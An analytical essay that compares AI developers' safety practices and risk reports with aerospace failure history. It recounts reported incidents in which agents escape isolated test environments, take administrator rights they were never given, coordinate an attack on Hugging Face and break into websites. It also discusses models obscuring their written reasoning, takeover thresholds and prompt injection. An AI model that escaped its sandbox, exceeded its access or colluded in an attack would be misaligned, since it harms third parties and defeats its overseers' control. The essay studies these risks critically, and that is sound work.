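Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in one AI incident and the economic damage was minimal, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, reports that 141,006 Anthropic test runs had unintended internet access. In three of them the model broke into real websites, and Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to look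 back. At that rate, about 1 in 47,000, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only a 2 percent chance of including even one break-in.

METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Like foam strikes on the shuttle, these cases are a better denominator for estimating the risk of catastrophe than the total number of uses. If 40 such cases had occurred without a catastrophe, the formula used for the foam would put the chance of catastrophe in the next one below about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The true chance may be far lower, but 40 cases are too few to show that. The formula also assumes that the next agent is no more capable than the earlier ones.

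### How developers use the record

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, lists "Experience with prior models" as part of its argument that risk is low. In a series of reports, the company has also rated the risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first rating. Anthropic then rated Claude Opus 4.6 and the much more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Axios reported an August rating in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

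| Date | Models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Models up to the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

Axios reports that Anthropic raised the August rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's report still relies on the safety record for one important claim, that models are unlikely to have a severe fault that appears only in particular situations. Mowshowitz summarises most of the support for this claim as "our experience suggests this". Experience is weak support here because such a fault stays hidden until the situation arises.

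Experience also matters more as models reach the top of formal tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether the model could automate research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that the best of these tests had also reached their limit by August.

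Some of the record comes from chats where one of Anthropic's safeguards was not running, though the company believed it was. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

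In its April report, Anthropic admitted errors that it considered harmless "for a model at this capability level", but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. NASA's reviewers, by contrast, treated O-ring damage that one flight had survived as a reason to accept such damage on the next.

### Refinement in use

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He argues that nobody can make a machine safe before there is a credible design for it, and that engineers will then improve AI step by step, as they did cars and aircraft. He thinks mistakes along the way may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity.

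The Comet is a fair test of the analogy because it was the first jet airliner. Its engineers learned from its failures, but only after two crashes had killed 56 people. Learning from failure worked because each crash was limited and left people able to ground the aircraft and investigate. LeCun assumes that AI failures will be limited in the same way, and the history of jets cannot show that they will.

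LeCun has also listed technologies that people once feared, such as the printing press and trains. Critics object that such a list includes only fears that proved unfounded, and so omits airships and some pesticides, which were as dangerous as people had warned. LeCun's defenders can reply that most inventions turn out acceptable, partly because regulators step in. That might justify mild optimism at the start, but it is weak evidence about a particular technology whose developers are reporting new kinds of failure.

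OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) defends gradual deployment by drawing on the company's limited internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to the company's chat service. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated computer, then published the results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It replayed some of the earlier situations, judged that the new safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour, and restored access.

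This is good evidence that limited use reveals failures that tests miss. It also shows that the earlier models' good behaviour had established little. The computer's isolation was already weak enough to break, but those models had stopped trying, much as Ariane 4 never produced a number large enough to overflow. Pausing did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

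OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the day it linked its own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The company said it had seen no "serious circumvention of safeguards" since restoring access. That may have been accurate for the monitored model, but OpenAI was not using its monitors of written reasoning on the tests that the other agents escaped from.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that organisations adopt AI slowly, and that a system must prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their view, a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would already have failed at the minor tasks.

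The agents at OpenAI took administrator rights on a research cluster that they had neither earned nor been given. This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on people deciding when to hand over power. The rest of the episode fits the normal-technology view better. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Its present monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The missing protections were ordinary, and OpenAI already had most of them.

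### A first try that must succeed

The main argument against relying on refinement is that at some point a single failure could be final. In a 2024 essay on "first critical tries", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed the first time that AI systems could take over from humanity if they tried. He distinguished several ways of reaching that point. One agent might be able to take over alone, or a group might do so by coordinating. Many agents might also succeed without coordinating, by trying at about the same time or through separate seizures of power that add up over years.

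Carlsmith thought people could plausibly avoid putting any single agent in a position to take over, and should try to. He thought it would be harder to avoid putting a group of agents in that position while superhuman agents work throughout the economy. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence about how well agents coordinate. Agents on separate tasks divided up work, and one that had hesitated to attack an outside company went ahead after another posted "GO". But others refused to take part, and some got in each other's way.

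Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can test an alignment method as often as they like on AI too weak to take over. The method must then work on AI strong enough to do so, because nobody could correct a failure at that point. They compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repair after launch.

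One reply is that if developers advance in small steps, the first model that could take over will differ only slightly from the last one that could not. Most of what they learned from earlier models should then carry over, so they would have had many rehearsals for the critical try. The bead in slow air supports this reply, because its drag stayed close to the predicted value just beyond the tested speeds.

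The reply fails if a model behaves well only because it expects misbehaviour not to work. Such a model could change abruptly once it expected misbehaviour to work, however small the step. Developers could not predict this from its good behaviour in weaker positions. It is uncertain whether any current model reasons this way, but models can already recognise some tests.

Carlsmith's point that AI may never reach such a threshold is a better reply, because limits on what a system can access do not depend on its motives. But this reply works only if the limits hold, and at OpenAI they did not. Amodei responded to the incident by saying that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

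Amodei also thinks that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any great extent. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, their safe record is also poor evidence about the safety of today's models.

### Normalization of deviance at AI companies

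Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, applies Vaughan's idea to companies that sell AI agents. Language models do not reliably follow instructions, and attackers can hide commands in web pages or documents that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Rehberger therefore argues that programs should check a model's output before acting on it. He writes that companies drop such checks because "it worked last time" and mistake the lack of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, wondered whether anyone would care until such an attack caused real economic harm.

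*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay, criticises particular decisions at Anthropic. According to the essay, Anthropic used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests and said it was "actively monitoring" this risk. The essay also says that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level before training models at the third. Anthropic reached the third level in May 2025, and the fourth was still undefined in April 2026.

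The use of Opus 4.6 on its own tests comes close to Vaughan's pattern. Anthropic identified a danger, recorded it, judged it tolerable and released the model. However, a single case does not establish a norm, and the essay offers no evidence that Anthropic later cited the decision as a precedent. If the essay is right about the unfinished safety level, Anthropic broke a commitment, but the case involved no warning sign that people learned to ignore.

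Changes to the rules themselves are closer to what happened with the O-rings. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has reworded its risk thresholds, and that the one for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects any leading developer to alter a threshold if its model crossed it in an apparently harmless way. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that the rules miss, and thinks their release decisions so far have been good.

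OpenAI's failure in May and June had a different cause. The people who saw the agents' messages did not get the information to those who could act on it, so nobody formally accepted the messages as normal. This resembles Challenger's last launch, which top officials approved without knowing that engineers had objected the night before. Restarting the tests in July was more like T2's decision to carry on after batch 5 without knowing what had gone wrong. OpenAI accepts much of this criticism. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that some early signs should have triggered a response sooner.

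Anthropic's risk ratings rose as harmless incidents accumulated, which is evidence against the charge. The company also decided not to release Model 2. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and says that the company's largest planned run of that kind would wait for more evidence of alignment. Both companies responded to harmless incidents with costly decisions, which NASA did not do for foam strikes before the loss of Columbia. Rehberger's criticism of companies that release agents while warning customers about them is harder to answer, because it concerns a weakness the companies know about and have not fixed.

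### AI releases and flight-test steps

Developers release models in stages, from internal use to small groups to the public, which resembles envelope expansion in flight testing. Flight testers need a measurement that changes before a failure, steps smaller than the remaining margin, a theory to check the results against, and someone with the authority to stop.

AI developers have some useful measurements. OpenAI found that agents increasingly sent unauthorised messages and probed their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Flight testers look for this kind of trend in a wing's vibration, but OpenAI found it only afterwards, by reading the agents' written reasoning with improved monitors.

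That measurement is also becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company is progressively less able to rely on models' written reasoning. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise some of those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any of it down. This is like flight-testing an aircraft whose sensors become less accurate as it goes faster.

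Nobody knows how large the steps are compared with the remaining margin. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as several release cycles' worth of progress at once. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. If the company kept the same interval between models, each step would now be about twice as large.

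In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The wait gives staff time to examine a model before it affects the next one, but it does not limit how much more capable the next one may be. Flight testers raise airspeed in steps of a set number of knots, and the wait is more like the pause between those steps, when engineers read the data.

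Fourteen days may also be too short if nobody is watching the right measurements. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and the alert that led to their discovery came 54 days later, on 19 July. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its filters were off. Fourteen days would be much more useful with monitors running and someone reading the alerts, since OpenAI believes its current system would have caught the relevant activity before the attack on Hugging Face.

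Theory is the weakest of the four. Pachocki writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from training to new situations and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Forecasts from smaller models only partly fill this gap. A flutter engineer can stop a flight because the damping is lower than predicted, even if it still looks adequate, but an AI developer without a prediction usually has to wait until the model's behaviour is plainly bad.

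Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In his view, the best argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems from other AI. Faster development might therefore reduce the danger from other AI but be harder to keep within known limits.

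The authority to stop work has improved most since July. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the most severe alerts come in, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA's usual launch rule did.

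Anthropic has given outside evaluators access like that of its own employees. According to Amodei's September essay, their jobs are to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Defending Anthropic's effort to lead competitors towards safer practices, Amodei wrote that "our track record validates the overall strategy". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not.

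The same month, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that no incident had prompted the delay. A flight-test team would normally want such a pause before a large step, even without a bad result. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it has not published a standard for judging that progress.
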